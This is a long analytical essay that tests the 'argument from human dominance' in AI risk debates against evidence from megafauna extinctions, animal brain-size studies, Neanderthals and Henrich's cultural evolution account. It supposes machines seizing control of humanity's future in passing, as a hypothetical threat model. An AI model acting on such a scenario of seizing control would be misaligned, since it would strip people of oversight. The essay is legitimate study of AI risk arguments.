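In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz (2026), of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, argues that people judge success by technology and control of the environment because humans are good at them. He suggests that a cheetah that could reason might rank species by speed. He instead proposes *persistence*, how long a lineage lasts before it dies out, because it applies to any organism, with or without a brain.

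Measured by longevity, humans are far behind some other groups of organisms. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long, with little change in form. Sharks have lasted more than 400 million years, and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion.

Klotz also points to the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. The animals that survived tended to be small, eat a varied diet, and live in burrows or water, and palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the survivors' typical traits. He further argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to reach agriculture and only 10,000 more to reach nuclear weapons. Klotz concludes that the long-run survival value of general intelligence is unproven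 and could be negative.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is uneven because "horseshoe crabs" covers *Limulus* and several related genera, while *Homo sapiens* is one species. Humans also belong to much older lineages, including the mammals, which survived the asteroid impact. Klotz could answer that he wants to date general intelligence, which is new. But every long-lived trait was once 300,000 years old, so being new is no evidence against it. He more or less accepts this when he says that the experiment is in its earliest stages. He also concedes that the comparison suffers from survivorship bias, since the ancient lineages anyone can point to are the ones that happened to last. No animal alive at the time of the asteroid impact had general intelligence, so the impact is no evidence of whether it helps.

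The difference between persistence and control matters more than these problems. Klotz grants that humans are ecologically dominant, and his argument concerns how long that will last. Suppose machines took control of humanity's future, ran it for five hundred years and then destroyed themselves. They would have persisted only briefly as a species, but people would still have lived under their control for centuries. Nuclear weapons are Klotz's best evidence that intelligence is dangerous to its owner, but they are also evidence of how much power it has brought.

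Horseshoe crabs illustrate the difference. They have existed for 450 million years, but companies now catch them by the hundred thousand and bleed them to test medicines for bacterial contamination. People decide how many crabs companies may take and whether a synthetic substitute replaces the blood.

Klotz's case bears on a different claim, that intelligence is the best adaptation evolution has produced. The first premise of the argument from human dominance does not depend on that claim.

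### When control began

In *Better without AI*, David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, objects that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". He says technologies that gave people significant power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than any increase in innate intelligence. A commenter quotes the passage under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the forum post about the single-case problem.

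The evidence that conflicts most with this is the disappearance of the *megafauna*, the large animals that lived on every continent except Antarctica until fairly recently. Of 57 species of land-dwelling, plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, Svenning and colleagues count only 11 that survived to the year 1000. Giant ground sloths, giant marsupials and most of the elephants' relatives had died out. If people killed them off, humans were far more powerful than chimpanzees long before farming began.

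Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, looked for traces of the same event in species that are still alive. Their method needs only one animal's genome per species. An animal has two copies of most of its genome, one from each parent. The smaller the population, the more recent the common ancestor of the two copies at any given spot tends to be, so fewer mutations have had time to build up between them. Estimating the age of that ancestor at many spots gives a rough history of the population's size.

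The study covered 139 species, the smallest of which was a 22-kilogram kangaroo. In its worldwide model, populations shrank by only about 3 per cent between a million and 50,000 years ago, and then by about 89 per cent. The turning point falls between 52,000 and 48,000 years ago worldwide, and between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago in individual regions. The largest species declined most.

Bergman and colleagues then tested whether climate could explain the decline. For each species, they fitted a model of temperature and rainfall to its numbers from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago and used the model to predict its later numbers. The predictions were accurate until about 75,000 years ago. After that, the real populations fell below them, and the gap widened in each 25,000-year window up to the present. Of the 32 models they compared, the one that predicted best used only the date when *Homo sapiens*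 arrived in each region, with no climate data, and a decline that began slowly and then accelerated.

This is good evidence against the simplest climate explanation, but it has weak points. The models represented climate by annual averages, which could miss a short, severe cold spell. In the Americas, the decline began before the earliest known arrival of people. Bergman and colleagues suggest that a cooling climate may have started it, or that people arrived earlier than archaeologists think. The most recent window shows by far the largest gap, but it covers both the last Stone Age hunters and the whole history of farming, so the genomes cannot show how much each contributed. The window from 50,000 to 25,000 years ago is more informative, because the gap was already clear then and nobody farmed.

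Svenning and colleagues rely more on the pattern of the extinctions, which overwhelmingly affected large animals, while plants, invertebrates and small vertebrates mostly survived. The losses happened at different times in different places, and were moderate in Africa and southern Asia, severe in the Americas and almost total in Australasia. Diverse communities of large animals had also been normal for at least 30 million years, through many changes of climate. Svenning and colleagues conclude that there is little support for a major influence of climate. However, their review and the genetic study come from largely the same group at Aarhus University, so the two should not count as independent.

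Other researchers are less sure:

- *Destructive by nature?*, an essay that assumes for its own purposes that humans were decisive, warns that archaeological sites with megafauna remains are rare. It cites two recent modelling studies that reached opposite conclusions, one blaming climate and the other humans.
- *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon*, a study of ancient DNA, thinks it likely that each ecosystem suffered its own combination of pressures.
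- For South America, *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* calls the evidence inconclusive.
- For Australia and New Guinea, *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* says that a handful of well-dated fossils could tip the balance either way.

The Australian evidence can be very thin. Earlier researchers thought a cut on the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo came from butchery. *Australia's First Peoples* argues that someone made it after the bone had dried or, more likely, fossilised, possibly while collecting fossils.

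Climate alone seems unlikely to have caused these extinctions, because large animals had survived earlier climate swings of the same kind. A mixture of causes remains quite possible in particular regions. But Chapman dates significant human power to only a few thousand years ago, which would mean that hunter-gatherers had almost no part in the extinctions, and few researchers now defend that view. People had also crossed open sea to Australia by about 50,000 years ago, while chimpanzees have never left the forests and woodlands of Africa.

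Chapman's claim is better supported for the preceding quarter of a million years. For most of that time, *Homo sapiens* had no clear effect on the world's large animals. The genomes, however, show mild declines in Africa and Eurasia before our species spread, and Svenning and colleagues mention emerging evidence that earlier human relatives began the losses more than 129,000 years ago. If that evidence holds up, some of the power over large animals is older than *Homo sapiens*.

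### What the date implies

Human control seems to have grown in at least three stages. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, people probably became able to wipe out large animals, though not necessarily on purpose. With farming, they began to decide what lived on the land. Our World in Data reports estimates that wild land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago, and that the most dramatic changes came after that. The third stage, control over most mammal life by weight, is more recent still. As late as the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined.

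The later we date the start of human control over other species, the harder it is to attribute that control to a change in the brain. If control began 50,000 years ago, our species had gone without it for about 83 per cent of its history. If it began with farming, the figure is about 97 per cent, and if it began in 1850, more than 99.9 per cent.

If human dominance began 50,000 years ago, a change in the brain that skulls don't show could help explain it. Klotz cites archaeological signs of symbolic thought and complex toolmaking from about 77,000 years ago, and a mutation may have led to them. If dominance began with farming or industry, a change in the brain is very unlikely to explain it. Human populations had spread across several continents long before either, and children from all of them can learn algebra. The brain that makes algebra possible therefore probably evolved before those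 populations separated, tens of thousands of years before anyone did any algebra. Something else must explain the delay, and accumulated culture is the obvious candidate.

Today's difference in power between humans and chimpanzees is a poor measure of the difference between their brains. Most of the difference in brains already existed 200,000 years ago, but very little of the difference in power did. The human brain may still have been necessary for everything that followed, since chimpanzees have had just as long and have not invented farming.

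### Emus, rats and malaria

In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski used "the argument from emus" to show that less intelligent creatures can defeat even organised groups of humans with all their technology. In November 1932 the Australian government sent soldiers with two machine guns to Western Australia, where about 20,000 emus were damaging the wheat. The birds scattered whenever the shooting started. The officer in charge claimed 986 kills for 9,860 rounds, and the army gave up after about a month.

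The soldiers failed to protect a harvest cheaply, but people could still threaten emus. When the government paid bounties instead, hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. On King Island and Kangaroo Island, off the southern coast, the local emus died out within a few decades of the arrival of European sealers and settlers, without any military campaign. Emus survive on the mainland partly because nobody has wanted to pay to get rid of them. Similarly, machines that could not easily manage people might still be able to destroy them or take the land they depend on.

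Human dominance is mostly dominance over large animals, which breed slowly and need a lot of room. Lack of effort may explain why people failed to get rid of emus, but it doesn't explain the survival of rats, cockroaches and the mosquitoes that carry malaria. People badly want to be rid of these and have spent enormous sums trying, yet malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. Smallpox was eradicated, but it had no animal host, and a single vaccination gave good protection. About 90 per cent of bacterial biomass lies deep underground, where people could hardly reach it.

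Defenders of the argument can point out that humans are large animals too. Humans grow up slowly and depend on farmland that is easy to find, so they are physically more like gorillas than rats. But there are eight billion humans, living in almost every climate on Earth, and they can see a threat coming and organise against it, which the megafauna could not.

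## Intelligence and success among other animals

If intelligence gave humans control over other species, it should give other clever animals at least a little control too. Humans are only one case, and these animals could provide more. Zoologists have not tested this exact idea, but for about two decades they have studied the related question of whether brainier animals survive better.

### Elephants, moths and leopards

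The elephants and moths that AI Impacts offers as a counterexample are a poor test because elephants would gain nothing by controlling moths. Elephants must affect many moths when they push over trees and turn woodland into grassland, but they have no reason to seek control. A better test would use two species whose interests conflict.

Chimpanzees and leopards meet that condition. Leopards kill chimpanzees, as *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out, so chimpanzees would be safer without them. A group of chimpanzees will sometimes mob a leopard and drive it away temporarily. But chimpanzees have never cleared a forest of leopards, which a human village armed with spears can do.

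Other pairs give mixed results. At Ngogo in Uganda, an unusually large community of chimpanzees hunted red colobus monkeys so heavily that the monkeys became scarce there. Some researchers think dingoes outcompeted the thylacine and the Tasmanian devil on mainland Australia partly because dingoes have larger brains. But on Guam, brown tree snakes that arrived in cargo around the end of the Second World War wiped out most of the native forest birds, including a crow, which belongs to one of the most intelligent families of birds.

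Among other animals, insects come closest to farming as humans do. Leafcutter ants grow a fungus for food, weed out its competitors and carry it with them when they found new nests. They control another species' growth and reproduction with brains of roughly a quarter of a million cells, and hardly anyone would attribute this to intelligence.

Anyone can collect stories like these on either side, so surveys of many species make better evidence.

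### Survival in the wild

Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to grow. According to the *cognitive buffer hypothesis*, they make up for this by letting an animal change its behaviour when food runs short or a new predator turns up. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 303 wild populations of 224 bird species by comparing the share of adults that died each year with brain size relative to body size. Species with relatively larger brains had lower death rates, even after allowing for region and for the similarity of related species.

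Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) reports that some cockatoos weigh about the same as a willow ptarmigan or spruce grouse but have brains three to four times as large. Between 6 and 12 per cent of cockatoos die each year, compared with about 35 per cent of willow ptarmigan and 50 per cent of spruce grouse. An adult can expect to live about ten more years at a steady annual death rate of 10 per cent, and about two more at 50 per cent.

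These birds are extreme cases that exaggerate what a brain can do. Cockatoos are parrots and grouse are game birds, so they also differ in diet, in the number of eggs they lay and in how much people hunt them. The researchers cautioned that they had no unambiguous proof that birds were surviving by changing their behaviour.

More recent work on primates supports the same conclusion. Large-brained primates take longer to grow up, so they face a longer period in which they could die before breeding. *Slowly but Surely* (2025) nevertheless finds that young primates survive better in larger-brained species. Brain size had about twice as strong an effect as body mass.

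### Survival in new places

People have released animals outside their native ranges for centuries, for hunting, for farming or by accident. Each release is a rough test of whether a species can cope with unfamiliar food, enemies and weather. *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 440 releases of 66 mammal species. It counted a release as successful if it left a persistent population, and excluded releases from the previous 20 years. About 77 per cent succeeded.

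Big animals tend to have big brains, so the researchers first had to account for body size. In their data, brain mass rose roughly as body mass to the power of two-thirds, so an animal eight times as heavy would typically have a brain four times as heavy. A species' *relative* brain size is how far its brain mass is above or below what would be expected for its body mass. Absolute brain size had no detectable effect on success, but relative brain size did, even after the researchers accounted for the number of animals released and the range of habitats each species could use.

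By a rough conversion, doubling the size of a species' brain without changing its body would multiply its odds of success by about 1.8 if the model used logarithms to base 10, or by about 3.8 if it used natural logarithms. This would raise the chance of success from the average of 77 per cent to 86 or 93 per cent. That is a useful advantage, but the number of animals released predicted success even better.

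The pattern recurs in several other groups, though not in all of them:

- In birds, larger relative brains also went with success, across 645 releases of 195 species.
- *Smart Moves* (2011) finds the same for amphibians and reptiles in six of seven regions of the world. In Australasia, the smaller-brained species did better, possibly because food is scarce there and brains are expensive to run.
- For fish, Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports an analysis of 133 releases of 17 species that found no effect.
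- Among parrots in the United States, *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* (2023) finds no sign that bigger-brained species were likelier to establish themselves. The only thing that mattered was how long ago the species had arrived. This was a cursory model, however, and it ignored the number of birds in the original population and how fast they bred.

All of these studies measure brains because nobody can give an intelligence test to hundreds of species. Brain size is a crude substitute. It does not reflect how densely the cells are packed or which parts of the brain have grown, and some of the tissue controls muscles or processes smells. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (2021) uses a more direct measure, how inventive a species' behaviour is. Among 247 bird species living outside their native range, the more innovative ones established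 themselves more often, so the benefit does not seem to be an artifact of measuring brains.

Establishing a population is still a modest achievement. Many introduced species settle in one valley and never spread, but the mammal study counts them as successes, just like species that overrun a continent.

### Extinction

Among living mammals, large brains seem to put species at greater risk of extinction, even though they help individual animals survive. Using data on several hundred species and the official international list of threatened animals, Abelson (2016) found in *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* that species with relatively large brains were more likely to be endangered, especially if they had small bodies. In Stanford News' *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*, he suggests that the energy a large brain needs may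 leave an animal with less in reserve, and that intelligence cannot solve some problems, such as polluted water.

*Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, Gonzalez-Suarez and colleagues, 2016) examined how brain size affects extinction risk in 474 species. It used path analysis, a statistical method that separates a trait's direct effect from its effects through other traits. Across mammals as a whole, it found no direct effect of brain size. But species with larger brains tended to have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, which made them more vulnerable. In primates, larger brains were also directly linked to greater risk.

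Slow breeding can cancel a survival advantage, as an invented example shows. For every 100 adults, a brainy species loses 10 a year and can raise 15 young to replace them, while a less brainy species loses 40 and can raise 60. Both populations are growing until people arrive and kill another 10 adults of each species every year. After a year of this, the brainy species falls to 95 while the other still grows, to 110, even though each adult of the brainy species is still much less likely to die.

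Klotz calls it a paradox that the same trait helps individuals and endangers species. His evidence for the benefit comes from birds and his evidence for the danger comes from mammals, so it does not quite establish that both occur in one group of animals. Parrots may come closer to showing both. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* (2022) finds that larger-brained parrots live longer, and notes that longer-lived species are also more likely to be threatened. But the biologist Louis Lefebvre, who worked on the bird studies, told the Harvard Gazette that populations of small-brained birds in England were declining faster.

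The mammal results also depend on the period. Abelson later studied 224 living and fossil carnivore species, going back to bear dogs that died out more than 33 million years ago. According to UT Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores*, doubling brain size considerably reduced the odds that a typical species would go extinct at any given time, but it made little difference for the largest tenth of species. A large brain seems to have helped carnivores survive the ordinary hazards of the past 40 million years, and may have become a disadvantage only when people began killing animals faster than slow-breeding species could replace their losses.

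The extinctions of large mammals since the last ice age began are a harder test, because both a changing climate and human hunters threatened the animals. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compares 50 species that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago with 291 surviving species. Brains do not fossilise, so the researchers measured the space inside the skull. At the same body size, survivors had brains 83 per cent larger on average.

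Most of that difference disappears once the analysis allows for ancestry. Related species resemble one another because they inherited the same traits, so ten extinct species of ground sloth don't provide ten independent tests of whether small brains make extinction more likely. The sloths also shared a slow way of life and lived in the Americas, where the animals had never met people. Any of these could have caused their extinction, even if brain size had no effect. When Dembitzer and colleagues compared species within the same broad group, such as carnivores or primates, the survivors' advantage fell to 53 per cent, and when they used the full family tree, it fell to 14 per cent.

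A difference of 14 per cent is still unlikely to be due to chance, and brain size improved the predictions of which species survived. But a model using only ancestry and body mass accounted for 81 per cent of the variation, and adding brain size raised this to just 84 per cent. Body mass mattered most, and it still does. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* (2026) finds that larger mammals, birds and reptiles on islands face a higher risk of extinction, and notes that they breed slowly, need more space and attract hunters.

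Dembitzer's result and the studies of living mammals could both be right, though they seem to conflict. If the large mammals with the smallest brains have already died out, studies of living species cannot include them. Among the surviving species, breeding speed may now matter more than intelligence.

### Neanderthals and other human relatives

Other human species are the closest we have to additional examples of high intelligence. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asked why neither the chimpanzees nor the Neanderthals had "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them. This is a reasonable explanation for the chimpanzees, but it works for the Neanderthals only if they were worse at anticipating and planning than the people who replaced them, which nobody has established.

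Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of the spread of *Homo sapiens* through Europe, and the timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence. Their brains were about as large as ours. They hunted big animals, used fire and fixed stone points to wooden shafts with tar they made from birch bark.

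The evidence for a cognitive difference is indirect. Modern human brains are rounder, which suggests that some regions grew differently, and a few genes that affect the growth of brain cells differ between the two species. Early modern humans in Europe also left far more ornaments and carved figures. But *Homo sapiens* left few such objects during most of its own history, so their scarcity does not prove lower intelligence.

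Other explanations need no difference in intelligence at all:

- *Numbers.* Neanderthal genomes point to small, scattered and sometimes inbred populations. A population like that can die out through inbreeding and a run of bad years even if it has no competitor.
- *Climate.* Europe went through sharp cold spells at about the right time. Neanderthals had survived earlier ones, so the cold is more convincing as a contributing cause than as the whole explanation.
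- *Interbreeding.* People whose ancestors come from outside Africa typically carry between 1 and 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. If 50,000 modern humans had absorbed 1,000 Neanderthals, the combined population would have started with about 2 per cent, so larger groups could have swallowed up some of the smaller ones.

These explanations can all be partly true, and intelligence may underlie one of them. For example, modern humans might have been more numerous because they were better at getting food or kept wider networks of friends and trading partners. But they could equally have been more numerous because their homeland was warmer.

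The two species had also lived in the same region much earlier, and may have met there. *Homo sapiens* was in what is now Israel by about 100,000 years ago, and Neanderthals were living there some 40,000 years later, by which time the earlier arrivals seem to have gone. If the modern human brain guaranteed victory, it is odd that victory took so long. A defender of that view would have to say that something changed in the meantime, either in the brain or in how people had learned to use it.

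*Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall human relative on the Indonesian island of Flores, fits the argument from intelligence better. Its brain was about the size of a chimpanzee's, and it vanished around 50,000 years ago, roughly when modern humans were moving through the region. Researchers have not yet found evidence of the two species together at any site.

Even if modern humans did drive out both of these relatives through superior intelligence, *Homo sapiens* won both times, so the encounters would not show that intelligence brings power to any other species. The Neanderthals' own history is more informative. They had large brains, tools and several hundred thousand years, but never came close to controlling the animals around them, although earlier human relatives may have begun to thin out the largest species. If we count Neanderthals as a second trial, and as a failure, the chance that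 great intelligence brings dominance in the next trial falls from 2/3 to 1/2 under Laplace's rule of succession. But *Homo sapiens* would also have counted as a failure 100,000 years ago.

### Whether any of this is evidence about control

The comparative studies support a modest survival benefit from relatively large brains, which help individual birds and primates stay alive and help many kinds of animals settle in new places. Their effect on whether a species lasts is less consistent, and it seems to be harmful among mammals today. None of these studies measured control over other species, and an animal can live longer without gaining any.

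To test directly whether cleverer species control others, researchers would need to take several hundred pairs of species that compete for the same land or food and record which species in each pair is cleverer and which excludes the other. Chimpanzees and leopards would be one pair, and crows and tree snakes another. Without such a survey, we can't rule out a weak tendency for the cleverer species to win.

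A strong tendency is much harder to believe, because its effects would be obvious. Great apes, elephants and dolphins are among the most intelligent animals alive, yet none controls the numbers or territory of other species to any great extent. Every great ape species except humans is endangered.

Defenders of the argument from human dominance can accept all this and still argue that intelligence gives a species control only above some threshold. Heat makes water boil, but someone who measured the steam from kettles at 20, 40 and 60 degrees would find almost no relation between temperature and steam. Similarly, if every animal except humans is below the threshold, differences in intelligence among them should have little effect on control, as we observe.

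This is a good reply, but a defender who accepts it can no longer say that smarter creatures generally overpower less intelligent ones and that machines would be the next instance. On the threshold view, that rule has held only for the species that crossed the threshold.

A defender of the trend could instead argue that it is very steep. If control doubled with every point of ability, and monkeys had 3 points, chimpanzees 5 and humans 15, control would be 8 for monkeys, 32 for chimpanzees and 32,768 for humans. The chimpanzees' advantage over monkeys would be tiny compared with the human advantage, and a leopard's teeth could easily outweigh it. A machine with 20 points would have 32 times as much control as humans. The animal evidence can neither rule out this curve nor support it, because the human case alone determines how steep the curve has to be.

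Both replies make other animals irrelevant to the argument. The argument then depends on whether what humans acquired and chimpanzees lack is greater individual intelligence or something else.

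## Individual intelligence and culture as causes of human power

There are two main explanations of what humans have and chimpanzees lack. The first is that each human brain is much better at solving problems. Becoming Human, a website on human evolution, describes a version called the *cognitive niche* theory, in which people evolved an "improvisational intelligence" that lets them work out new solutions within a lifetime, such as putting frog poison on arrow tips. The second is that people are powerful because they learn from one another. A hunter who isn't clever enough to discover frog poison can still use it if somebody discovered it generations ago and the knowledge survived.

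The second explanation depends on *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Its best-known defender is the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues for it in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

### Henrich's account

Henrich begins with faithful social learning, in which people closely copy skilled members of their group, including steps whose purpose nobody can explain. In the Colombian Amazon, women scrape, grate and wash bitter manioc, then leave it for days before cooking it. This removes cyanide. Boiling alone would get rid of the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide could still do damage over several years. A clever cook who dropped the tedious steps would save hours of work and see no harm for a long time, so copying is safer here than thinking for oneself.

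Accurate copying allows techniques to accumulate, because the longer a technique lasts, the more chances people have to improve it or combine it with another. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a technique correctly, it will pass through nine learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it will pass through 19, and at 99 per cent through 99. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) examines the effect of copying accuracy in a model that also includes new inventions, modifications and losses.

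Group size matters too, because a large, well-connected group has more people who might invent something and more experts to learn from. *What makes us smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) calls such a group a *collective brain*. It cites experiments in which Chinese and American participants believed that they understood something better merely because someone else in their group did. If that is typical, people will tend to overestimate how much of their society's ability is their own.

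In the last step of Henrich's account, individuals who are good at acquiring their group's useful knowledge leave more descendants. Natural selection then favours brains that learn well from others, and those brains can support still more culture. On this view, large human brains are partly a result of culture as well as a cause of it.

One of Henrich's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition. In 1861 three explorers, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King, ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The Yandruwandha gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. After Burke drove their helpers away with gunfire, the men gathered and ground nardoo themselves. Wills wrote in his diary that he was growing weaker despite eating plenty of it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys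 vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha prepared the flour with water in a way that probably removed much of the danger. Burke and Wills died that winter. King joined the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party found him in September.

The men were already exhausted and short of other food, so the nardoo may not have been the whole cause. But their brains were as good as those of the people around them, and their intelligence did not make up for the missing knowledge in time. The story doesn't show how much the brain contributes, because a chimpanzee at Cooper Creek would not have learned to prepare nardoo from the Yandruwandha either.

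### Tasmania and the size of the group

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 12,000 years ago, leaving a population of probably only a few thousand. Bone tools appear in the island's older archaeological layers but not in those from the last 3,500 years or so, and over the same period people largely stopped eating fish. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tool by Henrich's count, compared with hundreds on the mainland.

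In a 2004 paper, Henrich explained this as a loss of skill in a population too small to maintain it. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or insight. The average skill in the next generation changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how widely copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners. More learners mean more copies, so the best copy is likelier to surpass the original. The average holds steady when ln *N* equals α/β − 0.577. For a fairly simple skill with α/β of 7, that takes about 620 people. For a harder skill with α/β of 9, it takes about 4,550. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep the simple skill and slowly lose the hard one, though no individual had become any less intelligent. (The two ratios are invented.)

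Critics dispute both the model and the history. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers make more elaborate tools where food is riskier to get, so a simple toolkit could have suited Tasmanian conditions. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that neither the archaeological record nor studies of recent hunter-gatherers show that population size determines how complex a culture is. Giving up fish might also have been sensible if seals and shellfish provided more food for less work. In support of Henrich, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complicated ones, though the sample was small and the islands differed in other ways.

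The Tasmanian case is weak evidence that small populations cause technology to decline. It is better evidence that technology can change a great deal without any change in the brain, because neither side of the debate attributes the missing bone tools to a loss of intelligence.

### Tests on apes and children

If culture explains human power, the minds of young children should differ from those of apes mainly in the skills needed for learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this prediction on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. They chose children this young because they had not yet gone to school or learned to read.

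The 16 tasks tested physical and social skills. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included understanding a pointing finger, following someone's gaze, and copying a solution. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the physical trials right, and orangutans got 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right, roughly twice the apes' score. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to get food or a toy out of a tube. According to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), the children copied the demonstration, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

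Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans do not simply have more general intelligence, but their study compared apes with toddlers, not adult humans. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps* gives the apes' ages as 3 to 21 years, so many were fully grown. The finding that toddlers and chimpanzees are equally good at physical reasoning doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees are. People also ran all the tests, which may have helped the children on the social tasks, since only they were dealing with their own species.

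Later work casts doubt on how well the tests measure intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to get largely the same results as for apes, which have much larger brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Apes, monkeys and ravens may be about equally intelligent, or the tests may be too easy or too narrow to pick up large differences in reasoning. If the tests are too easy or too narrow, the tie between children and chimpanzees is less informative than it seems.

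Dean, Kendal and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), tested directly for cumulative learning. They gave groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the previous one and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. No capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children told each other what to do, copied each other and sometimes gave away the stickers they had won. Those who did more of this, or received more of it, got further.

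The experiment did not test children working alone, but *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, a follow-up co-written by Dean, did, and found that some could reach the final stage without help. So the box did not require knowledge beyond what one child could invent, and it is unclear how much the children's cooperation contributed. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner says the chimpanzees' failure does not prove that they have no cumulative culture. She points out that they can imitate, and may even teach one another to crack nuts.

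### Bees, chimpanzees and open-ended culture

Two experiments published in 2024 made it harder to distinguish human culture from animal culture. Alice Bridges and colleagues built a box that a bumblebee could open only by pushing a blue tab out of the way and then a red one. Only the second push led to sugar. Bees left alone with the box for up to 24 days never opened it. The researchers taught some bees the sequence by rewarding the first step early in training, then let untrained bees forage beside them. Five of 15 untrained bees learned to open the box without ever being rewarded for the first step.

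Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar test with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open and put the ball in. None worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and 14 others learned to do it over the next two months.

In both experiments, animals learned from others a technique they had not managed to invent. Humans invented both techniques and trained the first animals that used them, so neither study shows animals building up a technique without human help. But the studies make it hard to claim that only humans can learn from others something too difficult to discover alone.

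The anthropologist Thomas Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman (2024) proposed a different dividing line. They argue that other animals do have cumulative culture, such as whale song, but that it eventually stops growing, while human culture is *open-ended*. People can represent and pass on an apparently unlimited range of procedures, including long ones in which each step has steps of its own. Someone making a boat can stop to make a tool, and stop making the tool to find the right stone, without losing track of the boat.

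Open-endedness depends partly on individual minds. To build a boat, for example, someone has to hold the plan in their head. If Morgan and Feldman are right, humans differ from chimpanzees partly in having a mental ability that lets cultural accumulation continue, so accumulation alone is not the whole difference.

### Whether chimpanzees have better memories

Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) found a task at which a chimpanzee seemed to beat people. Five numerals appeared briefly on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, a five-year-old chimpanzee called Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80 per cent right. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to scan the screen, the students fell to about 40 per cent while Ayumu stayed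 near 80.

But Ayumu had practised with numerals for a long time, and the students had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) found that two people became as accurate as Ayumu after extensive practice. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) trained two students and reported that they did better than Ayumu. The original result therefore seems to reflect practice rather than a difference between species.

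This removes the usual evidence for Russell's remark that chimpanzees probably beat people at short-term memory. His reply to Kelly still works, because it requires only that another animal be better than people at some mental ability. If chimpanzees did have better working memories, it would be easier to believe that human brains are not better overall and that culture made the difference. The later studies remove that support, but the cultural account never depended on it.

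### What critics infer

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses the cultural account against the argument from human dominance. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from the other side of the world. Bob's power comes from intelligence, mostly that of Alice and everyone since rather than his own. He also lives among far more people and can coordinate with them by phone and through banks.

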